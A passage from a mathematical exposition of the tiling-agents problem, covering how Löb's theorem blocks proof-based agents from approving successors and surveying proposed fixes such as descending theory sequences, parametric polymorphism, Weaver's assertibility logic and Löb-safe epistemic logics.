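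This limit is acceptable for a proof-based agent, which is expected to miss some improvements. The Löbian obstacle is more troublesome because the agent may be unable to approve even a slightly improved copy of itself that nobody designed to fool the verifier. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can succeed if it has to judge only finitely many proposals by a score it can compute in a limited time. But they construct a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering the program's true performance.

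Testing successors in a simulation, which some critics prefer to proof, has a similar weakness. Soares and Fallenstein describe an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution.

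A last proposal is to let the agent change everything except its verifier. Some commenters on the tiling paper suggest making each version unable to build a successor without the same restrictions, and ask whether it would be so bad if the system could never improve its logic. One drawback is that the agent could not move to a very different design, such as one spread over many computers with no single verifier. The proposal also fails to supply the missing proof that what the successors prove will be true. If the verifier never changes, the agent can be sure that its successors will act only on proofs in T, but this is already given by (6).

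The designers could bypass this by building in a rule that the agent may take any action that preserves its verifier and leaves it with an equally good fallback. In the button example, this rule would let the agent wait at every step, because waiting preserves the verifier and the fallback of pressing the button is as good at the next step as it is now. The rule may look harmless to the designers because they believe that T is sound.

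## Sequences of theories in which each trusts the next

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory proves instances of its own soundness schema only for sentences it already proves. It may still prove the whole schema for a different theory, so an agent could approve a successor that reasons in that theory. Let "T trusts T′" mean that T proves the soundness schema for T′.

Two consistent theories that contain PA cannot trust each other. Trust requires at least that each theory proves the other consistent, so suppose that T and T′ do this. T proves that if T is inconsistent, then T′ proves T inconsistent. Since T′ also proves T consistent, T′ would then be inconsistent too. But T proves that T′ is consistent, so T proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) note in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that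 longer circles fail in the same way. An agent that relies on this kind of trust therefore needs a new theory for each rewrite.

### The finite ladder

The simplest sequence, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, starts with ZFC as R₀. Each further theory Rₙ₊₁ consists of Rₙ and the soundness schema for Rₙ:

∀k ∈ ℕ: □_Rₙ⌜φ(k̄)⌝ → φ(k), for every formula φ(k).

All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite number too large to reach from smaller ones by the operations that ZFC provides.

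An agent that reasons in R₇ can approve a successor that reasons in R₆, because the schema it needs is an axiom of R₇. That successor can approve one that uses R₅, and so on:

R₇ → R₆ → R₅ → R₄ → R₃ → R₂ → R₁ → R₀

Each of the seven arrows corresponds to one rewrite. The last agent reasons in ZFC and cannot use the same argument to approve another agent that reasons in ZFC. If an agent needs a proof even to keep its program running, it uses up a level at every step, whether or not it improves anything.

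The designers could instead start at level 10¹⁰⁰, which takes hardly any more text to define and is high enough that no physical machine would ever reach R₀. But an agent at level 7 would still have to reject another design at level 7, however good, and accept the same design at level 6. The levels keep the proofs from becoming circular, but a successor's level is unrelated to how well it will act.

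Fallenstein had described this limit in a 2012 forum post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. In the post's game, a character called Quirrell offers a program one successor after another. The program AI(7), which uses level 7 of a ladder built on PA, accepts AI(6) but cannot accept itself. Even if Quirrell always offers the program one level down, the game soon reaches AI(0), which has "run out of math to believe in". A program could use a quine to recognise exact copies of itself, but this would not help it judge different programs.

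The sequence of theories can continue past the finite levels. Level ω contains the axioms of every Rₙ, level ω + 1 adds the soundness schema for level ω, and so on. An agent at level ω + 2 can approve a successor at ω + 1, which can approve one at ω. Level ω trusts every finite level but not itself, so the next successor must use a finite level, such as 1,000, and after 1,000 more rewrites the theory is ZFC again. Each successor uses a smaller ordinal, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends, which is also why Goodstein sequences reach 0. Starting at a larger ordinal only lets the agent postpone choosing how many rewrites it will have.

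### An endless descent

To allow endless rewrites, each theory must trust the one with the next *higher* number. The obvious attempt is a sequence D₀, D₁, D₂, … in which each Dₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁. This definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma shows that such theories exist.

All of them are inconsistent. To prove this, let A be the sentence "some Dₙ is consistent", and reason in the theory PA + A:

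1. By A, some Dₙ is consistent.
2. This Dₙ trusts Dₙ₊₁, so it proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent. It therefore proves A.
3. Dₙ also contains PA, so it proves everything that PA + A proves.
4. Since Dₙ is consistent, PA + A is consistent.

PA + A thus proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA therefore proves that A is false, and since PA is sound, every Dₙ is inconsistent.

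Step 2 of the proof requires only that each theory prove the next one consistent, but PA must prove this for all n at once. Łełyk and Walsh credit the general result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. If a program can list a sequence of consistent theories that extend PA, then PA cannot prove "for every n, the nth theory proves the next one consistent". An endless descent is therefore possible only if PA can prove each step but not the general claim.

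### Conditional trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a sequence with this property. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each theory Wₙ consists of PA and the axioms

ψ(n̄) → ∀k ∈ ℕ: (□_Wₙ₊₁⌜φ(k̄)⌝ → φ(k)), for every formula φ(k).

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n̄) for any particular n by checking that number, so each Wₙ trusts Wₙ₊₁ outright. But PA cannot prove ∀n ψ(n), because that would prove that ZFC is consistent. The argument against the naive descent therefore does not apply.

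A comment on the forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* credits Jacob Hilton with a proof that the theories are consistent. The proof starts inside ZFC, with the assumption that ZFC is inconsistent:

1. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZFC.
2. PA can check n and prove that ψ(n̄) is false. The extra axioms of Wₙ then hold trivially, so Wₙ has the same theorems as PA, and they are all true.
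3. The extra axioms of Wₙ₋₁ state that the theorems of Wₙ are true, so these axioms are true as well. The same reasoning applies to Wₙ₋₂ and each theory before it, down to W₀.
4. W₀ is therefore consistent.

So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then W₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if W₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If W₀ were inconsistent, the contradiction could be verified in ZFC, so ZFC would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. Hence if ZFC is consistent, so is W₀. The later theories are then consistent too, because if Wₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Wₙ would prove both that Wₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

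The theories are consistent but unsound, because each of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "ZFC is consistent", and add it to every theory in the sequence:

1. C implies ψ(n) for every n, so Wₙ + C trusts Wₙ₊₁. PA can prove this for all n at once.
2. Wₙ + C also proves that Wₙ₊₁ + C is consistent. If it were not, Wₙ₊₁ would prove that C is false. Since Wₙ + C trusts Wₙ₊₁, C would then be false, but C is an axiom.
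3. The theories Wₙ + C therefore meet the condition that made the naive descent inconsistent, so they are all inconsistent.

If adding C to Wₙ gives a contradiction, then Wₙ proves that C is false. Each Wₙ therefore proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, although for any particular number, Wₙ can prove that the number does not code one.

Agents that use these theories fall into the procrastination paradox. At step n the agent reasons in Wₙ. Because Wₙ trusts Wₙ₊₁, the agent can prove that it will press the button later, so it doesn't press it now. The same happens at every step, so the agent never presses the button. The theories are consistent because they imply that the trust ends at some step whose number encodes a contradiction in ZFC.

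In 1988, the logician Albert Visser had already built a sequence with the same strength and fault. Łełyk and Walsh's version of his proof uses the condition that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice.

A version with truth predicates has the same problem. Tarski's way of adding truth predicates to arithmetic lets each predicate cover only sentences that contain lower-numbered predicates. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* reverses the order, so that each predicate covers sentences with higher-numbered ones, again under the condition ψ(n). The post then applies Stephen Yablo's paradox, which uses an endless list of sentences Y₀, Y₁, Y₂, …, each amounting to "all the later sentences are untrue". If Y₀ holds, then Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ and all the others are untrue. But if Y₂, Y₃ and the others are untrue, then Y₁ is true, which is a contradiction.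 The theory therefore refutes Y₀ and, in the same way, every other sentence on the list. Yet if all of them are untrue, each of them is true, so the theory cannot be right about its own truth predicates.

### Trusting only Π1 sentences

A sound sequence is possible if each theory asserts less about the next. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that came out of work with Paul Christiano at a workshop in December 2013. It replaces the soundness schema with a statement of consistency:

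Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n̄) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)).

Hilton's proof carries over almost unchanged. If ZFC were inconsistent and n were the smallest code of a contradiction, Tₙ would be equivalent to PA, Tₙ₋₁ to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, and the rest of the argument is the same. This time the theories Tₙ are also sound, because the only axiom Tₙ adds to PA is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and Tₙ₊₁ is in fact consistent.

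For any particular n, Tₙ proves ψ(n̄) and hence Con(Tₙ₊₁). This is enough for it to trust Tₙ₊₁ about Π1 sentences, which state that every number passes some mechanical check. Let φ(k) be ∀m χ(k, m), where a computation can decide χ(k, m) for any k and m. In Tₙ:

1. Suppose that Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(k̄), but φ(k) is false.
2. Then χ(k, m) fails for some number m.
3. PA can carry out the check for this m, so PA proves that φ(k̄) is false.
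4. Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it proves both φ(k̄) and its negation.
5. But Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so φ(k) must be true.

Tₙ therefore proves ∀k (□_Tₙ₊₁⌜φ(k̄)⌝ → φ(k)) for every Π1 formula φ. The argument that made Wₙ unsound does not work here, because it relied on trusting Wₙ₊₁ about "ZFC is inconsistent", which has the form "some number fails a check" and so is not Π1.

An agent can use T₀ now, T₁ after its first rewrite, T₂ after the second, and so on indefinitely. Its goal has to be a Π1 sentence. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", meaning "for every time t, the agent has not destroyed the world by time t". This is Π1 if the world is computable, so that a finite calculation can determine what has happened by a given time. "Press the button eventually" is not Π1, because no finite amount of waiting can prove it false. These agents therefore cannot in general rely on a successor's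 proof that the button will be pressed.

Each theory is still weaker than the one before it. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, because the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is Π1, and it also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot. But logicians also measure a theory's strength by assigning it an ordinal, and this ordinal never increases along the sequence and can decrease only finitely many times. From some point on, all the theories therefore have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the ordinal of PA.

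The choice of ZFC in ψ is somewhat arbitrary. Fallenstein notes that ψ(n) can instead mean that n does not code a contradiction in T₀. The consistency proof then assumes only that PA, PA + Con(PA), PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on are consistent, and it needs no set theory.

### Comparing discounted utilities with a Π1 sentence

The target theorem compares two expected utilities, and these may be infinite sums, so it is not obviously Π1. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put it in this form. Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives t steps from now if it takes action a after observation o. Let the discount weights γₜ have the finite sum c. The target theorem then becomes

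(8) Σ γₜ · EU(ō, ā, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · EU(ō, π_fb(ō), t),

where both sums run over all t from 0 on. It is equivalent to a statement about finite sums:

(9) For all m, k ∈ ℕ: Σ_{t≤m} γₜ · EU(ō, ā, t) + Σ_{t>m} γₜ ≥ Σ_{t≤k} γₜ · EU(ō, π_fb(ō), t).

The left side of (9) is the proposed action's utility up to time m, with the maximum of 1 at every later step. The right side is the fallback's utility up to time k, with 0 at every later step. If (8) holds, so does (9), because the left side of (9) is at least as large as that of (8) and the right side is at most as large. Conversely, if (9) holds for all m and k, then (8) holds in the limit, because the weight remaining after time m goes to zero as m grows.

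Suppose the weights are 1, ½, ¼, …, which add up to 2. The proposed action yields 0.3 at every step, for a total of 0.6, and the fallback yields 0.4 at every step, for a total of 0.8. A finite calculation shows that the comparison is false. In its first four steps, the proposed action yields 0.5625. The remaining weight is 0.125, so the action can reach 0.6875 at most. The fallback has already yielded 0.7 in three steps. A true comparison would pass this test for every m and k.

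For (9) to be Π1, a computer must be able to carry out the test for any given m and k. It can compute the infinite sum in (9) as c minus the weights up to m, but the weights, their sum c and all the values EU(o, a, t) must be computable fractions. Until now the agent's utility function did not have to be computable. With this restriction, an agent that uses Tₙ can show that if its successor proves such a comparison in Tₙ₊₁, the comparison is true.

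The method also depends on comparing actions with ≥ rather than >. "Action a is strictly better than the fallback" means that at some time, the utility a has already earned exceeds the most the fallback could still reach. This is an existential claim, so it is Σ1 rather than Π1, and Tₙ's trust does not cover it. A Gödel machine that compares programs with > would need a stronger kind of trust.

### How much trust an endless sequence allows

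Łełyk and Walsh examine how far such trust can go. A theory is n-consistent if it remains consistent when we add any true Πₙ sentence. (A Πₙ sentence is like a Σₙ sentence, but its quantifiers begin with ∀ instead of ∃.) Proving that a theory is n-consistent is the same as proving that its Σₙ and Πₙ₊₁ theorems are true. Ordinary consistency is the case n = 0, which is why Fallenstein's theories can trust one another about Π1 sentences. The known results for sequences that a program can list are as follows:

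| What each theory correctly proves about the next | Theorems of the next theory that it can rely on | Does such a sequence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Π1 | Yes |
| It is 1-consistent | Σ1 and Π2 | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent | Σ2 and Π3 | No |
| It is sound | all | No |

The second line would cover strict comparisons between utilities. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh had proved both this possibility and the impossibility on the third line in 2021. The impossibility proof follows the one against the naive descent, with a larger sentence in place of A. Let E be the sentence "there is a listable sequence of theories containing PA in which the first theory is 2-consistent and each theory proves the next one 2-consistent". In PA + E:

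1. Let S₀, S₁, S₂, … be such a sequence, and let F be the sentence "from S₁ on, each theory proves the next one 2-consistent".
2. F is true. It has the form "for every n, there is a proof", so it is Π2.
3. Since S₀ is 2-consistent, S₀ + F is consistent.
4. S₀ proves that S₁ is 2-consistent. So S₀ + F proves that the sequence starting with S₁ has all the required properties, and hence proves E.
5. S₀ also contains PA, so PA + E is consistent.

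By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA + E is then inconsistent, so PA refutes E and no such sequence exists. If the theories are only 1-consistent, step 3 fails, because adding a true Π2 sentence to a 1-consistent theory may produce a contradiction.

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether sequences at the third level could exist if no program has to list them. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. If the formula specifies the axioms of each theory, a Π1 formula can describe such a sequence but a Σ1 formula cannot. If the formula instead specifies, for each theory, a program that lists its axioms, and each theory uses this formula to identify the next, then a Π2 formula can describe such a sequence but a Σ2 formula cannot.

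A series of agents that calculate their successors' theories by a fixed program can't use any of these further sequences. Such agents can correctly trust each other about Π1 sentences and, with another construction, about Π2 sentences, but not about everything their theories can express. Even the possible sequences are somewhat unnatural. Łełyk and Walsh remark that such constructions generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to find a descending sequence of natural theories.

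### Safe for κ more steps

Fallenstein's earlier proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets the agent keep one theory throughout. It borrows its name from programming, where the term describes code that works in the same way for every type of data. The language of arithmetic gets a new constant κ, which stands for some number without any axiom to fix which one. The theory P consists of PA in this larger language and, for every sentence C(κ), the axiom

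if κ > 0 and □_P⌜C(κ)⌝, then C(κ − 1).

Inside the quotation, κ is the symbol itself, not a numeral for its value. The axiom resembles a soundness schema for P, except that each use of it lowers κ by 1.

This difference makes P sound for every value of κ, as we can prove by induction. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because their condition κ > 0 is false. Now suppose that all theorems of P are true when κ is k, and let κ be k + 1. If P proves C(κ), then C(k) is true by assumption, and this is what the axiom requires because k is κ − 1. So the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are also true when κ is k + 1.

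The agent takes an action only if P proves that it is safe for κ steps, meaning that nothing bad happens during that time. Suppose an action does no harm at the present step and leaves the agent's code unchanged. The agent can reason in P as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the present step is safe.
3. At the next step, my successor will act only if P proves that its action is safe for κ steps.
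4. By the axiom, that action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
5. The present step and the next κ − 1 steps together make κ steps, so my action is safe for κ steps.

(To apply the axiom to an action it does not know in advance, the agent needs a version that allows free variables and quasi-quotation.) The agent can thus approve an exact copy of itself, with the same theory, any number of times. P is sound whatever κ is, so if it proves an action safe for κ steps, we can conclude from outside P that the action is safe for any number of steps.

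The agent itself cannot draw this conclusion. P proves "if κ > 0, then P is consistent" but can't prove that κ > 0. The agent also can't use the axiom to show that its successor will be safe for the next ten steps, only that it will be if κ is large enough. The designers therefore have to state the agent's goals in terms of κ, which doesn't work for some goals. For example, the agent can't prove that an action will lead to someone pressing a button within κ steps, because this is false when κ is 0. The method suits goals of preventing something at every step, much like the Π1 goals above.

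### A test for programs that choose successors

Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) reduces the problem to two questions that a program X can be asked: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, as does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X may consult an oracle for provability in PA.

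A program that takes the chocolate and rejects every successor is a winner, but it can never improve. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself is also a winner, but it rejects any successor whose code differs even trivially. Slepnev compares these with Prisoner's Dilemma programs that always defect or that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

A third program takes the chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. This program is a winner, but it cannot accept itself. Let N be a program that refuses chocolate. If the third program is a winner, it does not accept N, so PA does not prove that N is a winner, which means PA is consistent. Therefore, if PA proved that the third program is a winner, it would also prove that PA is consistent.

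Slepnev then has X accept Y if PA proves the sentence s, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, but it also accepts every loser. If PA proves s, then X accepts Y. A winner accepts only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, which means s is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □s → s, and by Löb's theorem it proves s for every Y.

The rule that works counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves the following sentence:

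for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't lose within n steps.

X accepts itself, because the sentence is trivial when Y is X. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. X wins, by induction on the number of steps. It takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. PA is sound, so no program that X accepts can lose in one step either, and therefore X can't lose within two steps. Then no program it accepts can lose within two steps, and the argument continues for every number of steps.

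Löb's theorem does not make X accept everything here. If X accepts Y and can't lose within n + 1 steps, then Y can't lose within n steps. The rule requires the same number on both sides, but these differ by one, so the argument that made s provable fails. Parametric polymorphism avoids Löb's theorem in a similar way, by lowering κ.

In the comments, Slepnev reports a different rule that Wei Dai proposed, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. If PA is sound, X would accept every program in the chain, so all of them take the chocolate. Slepnev found a program that passes his own rule but not Dai's, so the two rules are not equivalent.

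### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor adapted Slepnev's test in *Working through a small tiling result*, a forum post of May 2025. Payor's starting point is the third program, which accepts only successors that it can prove to be winners. He suggests that it can't accept itself because it would need one proof of fixed length that all future proofs, of any length, are trustworthy. His alternative requires only a proof that each new successor will come with a proof of its own. He calls a program good if

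- it takes the chocolate, and
- for every successor Y that it accepts, there is a proof that Y is good.

The definition uses the word "good" only inside a statement about provability, so the diagonal lemma can turn it into a formula. One commenter worried that many formulas might fit the definition and that agents using different ones would not trust each other, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all such formulas provably equivalent.

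Let B be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if and only if there is a proof that Y is good. To show that B is good, we have to show that if there is a proof that Y is good, then there is a proof that Y is good. This is trivial, so the theory proves that B is good, and B accepts itself. B also accepts the third program and every successor that the third program would accept.

B never proves that its successors will take the chocolate. To conclude that they will, we have to assume from outside the theory that it is sound. Then a successor with a proof of goodness is good and takes the chocolate, as do the successors after it. The rule is also sensitive to small differences in design. Suppose another program accepts Y if there is a proof that *there is a proof* that Y is good. To approve this program, B would have to show that a proof of a proof guarantees a proof, and by Löb's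 theorem it can't show this in general. Payor calls the method "quite brittle" and credits the idea to a forum user called Giles, who had proposed it 13 years earlier.

The chocolate test also suits this method because every program in the chain has to do its part. In the corresponding definition for the button, a program would be good if it presses the button *or* hands over to a successor that is provably good. Let Z be the program that always waits and hands over to itself. Then Z is good exactly if there is a proof that Z is good. The statement that Z is good is therefore a Henkin sentence, which is provable by Löb's theorem, so B's counterpart would accept Z and no program would ever press the button.

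## Assertibility and restricted logics of belief

Another way around Löb's theorem is to keep one theory and change what the agent must establish about a sentence before acting on it. The simplest such proposal is the forum post *escaping the loebian obstacle*. An agent that reasons in a theory T must already believe that T is sound, or it would have no reason to act on T's theorems. The post calls this belief metalogical, meaning that the agent holds it outside T, and argues that it lets the agent accept a proof in T from any source.

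This works for an assistant that only proves theorems in T. However, an agent that acts on the belief in effect reasons in a stronger theory, T plus the soundness schema for T. A successor of the same design also reasons in the stronger theory, but the parent's belief covers only T.

### Assertible sentences

Weaver has the agent act on sentences that are "assertible", meaning that a perfect rational justification for them exists. Such a justification is a proof in the informal sense of a compelling argument, not a derivation in a fixed formal system. Write A⌜φ⌝ for "φ is assertible". The sentence φ may itself contain A. The axioms are:

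- A⌜φ ∧ ψ⌝ ↔ (A⌜φ⌝ ∧ A⌜ψ⌝), and the same with ∨ in place of ∧;
- A⌜∀n φ(n)⌝ ↔ ∀n A⌜φ(n̄)⌝;
- ∃n A⌜φ(n̄)⌝ → A⌜∃n φ(n)⌝;
- A⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (A⌜φ⌝ → A⌜ψ⌝);
- φ → A⌜φ⌝, which Weaver calls capture.

Provability in PA does not satisfy all of these. PA does not prove φ → □φ in general, and it can prove every instance of a general claim without proving the claim itself, as with the termination of Goodstein sequences. A truth predicate would satisfy them all, as well as the converse of capture, A⌜φ⌝ → φ, which Weaver calls release and leaves out.

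He also uses intuitionistic logic for formulas that contain A. In this logic, one may not assume "φ or not φ", and refuting "not φ" does not prove φ. He keeps the usual logic for ordinary sentences of arithmetic.

The sentence L, which amounts to "I am not assertible", makes both restrictions necessary. If L held, capture would make it assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false, and ¬L is assertible. Release would then give a contradiction, because A⌜L⌝ → L and ¬L together imply that L is not assertible, which is what L states. Assuming that L either is or is not assertible would make 0 = 1 assertible. If L is assertible, then L and ¬L both are, and so is 0 = 1. If L is not assertible, then L holds, which contradicts ¬L, so 0 = 1 is again assertible.

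### A theory that calls its own theorems assertible

Let S be PA or a stronger theory of arithmetic. Weaver's theory S_A adds the axioms for A, and one more axiom stating that all the others are assertible. S_A then proves a single sentence about all its own theorems:

for every g, if g is the code of a theorem of S_A, then A(g).

The proof goes through a derivation line by line. The last axiom is assertible by capture, so all the axioms are. The axioms for → and ∀ ensure that the rules of proof preserve assertibility. Every line is therefore assertible, including the last.

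S_A also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Like PA, it proves that for each number n, "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. Each of these cases is then assertible, and by the axiom for ∀ so is their generalization, which is the consistency statement. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S_A cannot prove the consistency statement itself.

Weaver then adds a rule that if φ licenses an action, A⌜φ⌝ licenses it too. The rule handles all four kinds of trust from his earlier list, including the disjunctive kind. In Muehlhauser's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), Weaver describes an agent that will build a spaceship only if the ship won't blow up. The agent has proved that the ship is safe if a conjecture is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, the ship's safety is assertible by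 capture. If it is false, the ship's safety is assertible because every theorem is. The ship's safety is therefore assertible in both cases, so the rule allows the agent to build it.

### The gap between assertible and true

Working outside S_A, Weaver proves that if S is sound, S_A never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that such a sentence is assertible. Consistency of S is not enough. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but if S is this theory, S_A proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

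The agent cannot use this guarantee, because it reasons inside S_A. All the axioms for A remain true if we declare every sentence assertible. So even if all theorems are assertible, false sentences could be assertible too.

S_A even refutes the claim that 0 = 1 is *not* assertible. As shown above, ¬L is assertible, so if L were also assertible, 0 = 1 would be. Therefore, if 0 = 1 is not assertible, neither is L. But then L would be true, and L is false. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, draws the same conclusion in a later system, which he proves consistent. In ordinary logic the two negations would cancel, and 0 = 1 would be assertible. Weaver takes the result to mean only that we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible.

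Weaver (2025) accepts this consequence. He writes in *Truth and meaningfulness* that a compelling proof of 0 = 1 would be outrageous, but that this does not make it impossible. If we adopted release because we were sure that no such proof exists, we would then use release in further proofs, and we would have to be sure that none of those proves 0 = 1 either. This is a good reason to leave release out, but without it, the agent with the spaceship concludes only that the ship's safety is assertible, not that the ship is safe. Its designers have decided that this is enough.

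### One agent licensing another

With assertibility, the successor derivation works in a modified form. Whether the successor takes its fallback action or acts on a proof, the parent can show that "this action is at least as good as the fallback" is assertible. The axiom for ∀ extends this to all observations, so the parent can prove that its own target theorem is assertible. Weaver's rule then lets it act.

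However, a successor that follows the same rule may itself act after proving only that a comparison is assertible. The parent can then show only that it is assertible that the comparison is assertible, and each further generation adds another "assertible".

Weaver therefore counts the "assertible"s in front of the agent's goal G. Let A^k⌜G⌝ stand for G with k of them. An agent that needs to prove A⁹⌜G⌝ can build a successor that needs to prove A⁸⌜G⌝, and so on. All these agents use the same theory, but the chain ends after nine successors with an agent that has to prove G itself. In the button example, this last agent cannot pass the task on, so it has to press the button if no earlier agent has.

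For an endless chain, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … to the theory, with the axioms κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. The *i*th agent must prove that its action leads to A^κᵢ⌜G⌝. Ordinary numbers cannot decrease forever, so the constants can only stand for the extra numbers in nonstandard models. The axioms are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them.

Procrastination then returns. Each agent can show that its successor will act only on a proof of A^κᵢ₊₁⌜G⌝, which gives the agent the A^κᵢ⌜G⌝ it needs, so waiting is acceptable at every step.

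The licence in fact excludes nothing at all. Weaver told Muehlhauser that all the agents in the chain are equally strong, because shifting κ by one turns each agent into its predecessor without changing what it can prove. The theory can verify this and use it as follows, for any G that doesn't mention the constants:

1. Suppose the theory proves A^κ₁⌜G⌝.
2. Replacing every κᵢ with κᵢ₊₁ throughout the proof, including inside quotations, gives a proof of A^κ₂⌜G⌝.
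3. Every theorem is assertible, so A^κ₂⌜G⌝ is assertible.
4. One more "assertible" in front of A^κ₂⌜G⌝ makes A^κ₁⌜G⌝, so A^κ₁⌜G⌝ holds.

By Löb's theorem, the theory proves A^κ₁⌜G⌝ even when G is 0 = 1. Every agent may therefore take any action. The finite chain avoids this because its numbers are fixed and cannot be shifted.

Weaver called the endless chain nonstandard and said that he preferred Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. He also felt that the way researchers had posed the problem was missing something essential.

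### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and game theorists usually use an operator for knowledge or belief to describe what an agent accepts. Kφ means "the agent knows φ", and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) asks what happens to the standard logics when the agent can consider self-referring sentences.

Löb's theorem needs the three derivability conditions, which have counterparts here. D1 becomes necessitation (the agent knows every theorem of the logic), D2 becomes distribution (it knows what follows from what it knows), and D3 becomes positive introspection (if it knows something, it knows that it knows it). The standard logics satisfy all three:

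| Logic | Source of positive introspection | Assumption that then gives a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| S4, for knowledge | an axiom | what the agent knows is true |
| S5, for knowledge | follows from truth and negative introspection (an agent that does not know something knows that it doesn't) | what the agent knows is true |
| KD45, for belief | an axiom | the agent's beliefs are consistent |
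| Kraus and Lehmann's logic, for both | follows from the other axioms | both of the above |

In S4 and S5, Kφ → φ is an axiom, so by necessitation the agent knows it. By Löb's theorem the agent then knows every φ, so every φ is true, including 0 = 1. In KD45, the agent does not believe 0 = 1, so "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" holds trivially. The agent believes this conditional by necessitation, so by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1, a contradiction.

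One could reply that these logics have no self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people have no trouble with sentences like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", and that game theorists themselves define common knowledge with a self-referring sentence, "φ, and everybody knows this sentence."

He blames positive introspection and proposes two logics without it. Agents in these logics know only truths and have consistent beliefs, but they may know something without knowing that they know it. They also lack negative introspection. In the first logic, an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. In the second, it is enough that the agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ.

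Removing positive introspection does not solve the problem for knowledge. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, recounts a theorem that Richard Montague published in 1963, which needs only the truth axiom and necessitation. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know N":

1. If the agent knew N, N would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know N.
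2. This is what N states, so the logic proves N.
3. By necessitation, the agent knows N, which contradicts step 1.

Both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the truth axiom and necessitation, so they too are inconsistent if such a sentence is available. To show that they are safe, he proves that Löb's theorem does not follow from their axioms, but his proof uses models in which no sentence refers to itself. The belief part of his logics has no truth axiom, so Montague's argument does not apply to it.

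*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) restores consistency by weakening the assumption that the agent knows that its own knowledge is true, in a logic without necessitation. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) points out that for a knowledge predicate, believing in one's own soundness leads to a contradiction, whether or not one is sound. It also recalls Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective knowledge. A mathematician might be convinced by experience that her mathematics is sound, and still deny that this is mathematically provable.

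Gorbow instead uses a separate truth predicate to state the truth axiom as "everything the agent knows is true". If the system also has necessitation, it cannot allow the inference from "φ is true" to φ for every sentence φ, because Montague's contradiction would return.

The truth axiom is the part that helps an agent approve a successor. If the parent knows that whatever its successor knows is true, it can complete the successor derivation immediately, but it can also complete the argument for waiting. And a logic that is inconsistent by Montague's theorem proves everything anyway. If the parent has only beliefs, or does not know that its knowledge is true, it does no better than an agent that uses ZFC. A proof-based agent also cannot choose to drop positive introspection, because D3 is a fact about formal proofs that its theory can verify.

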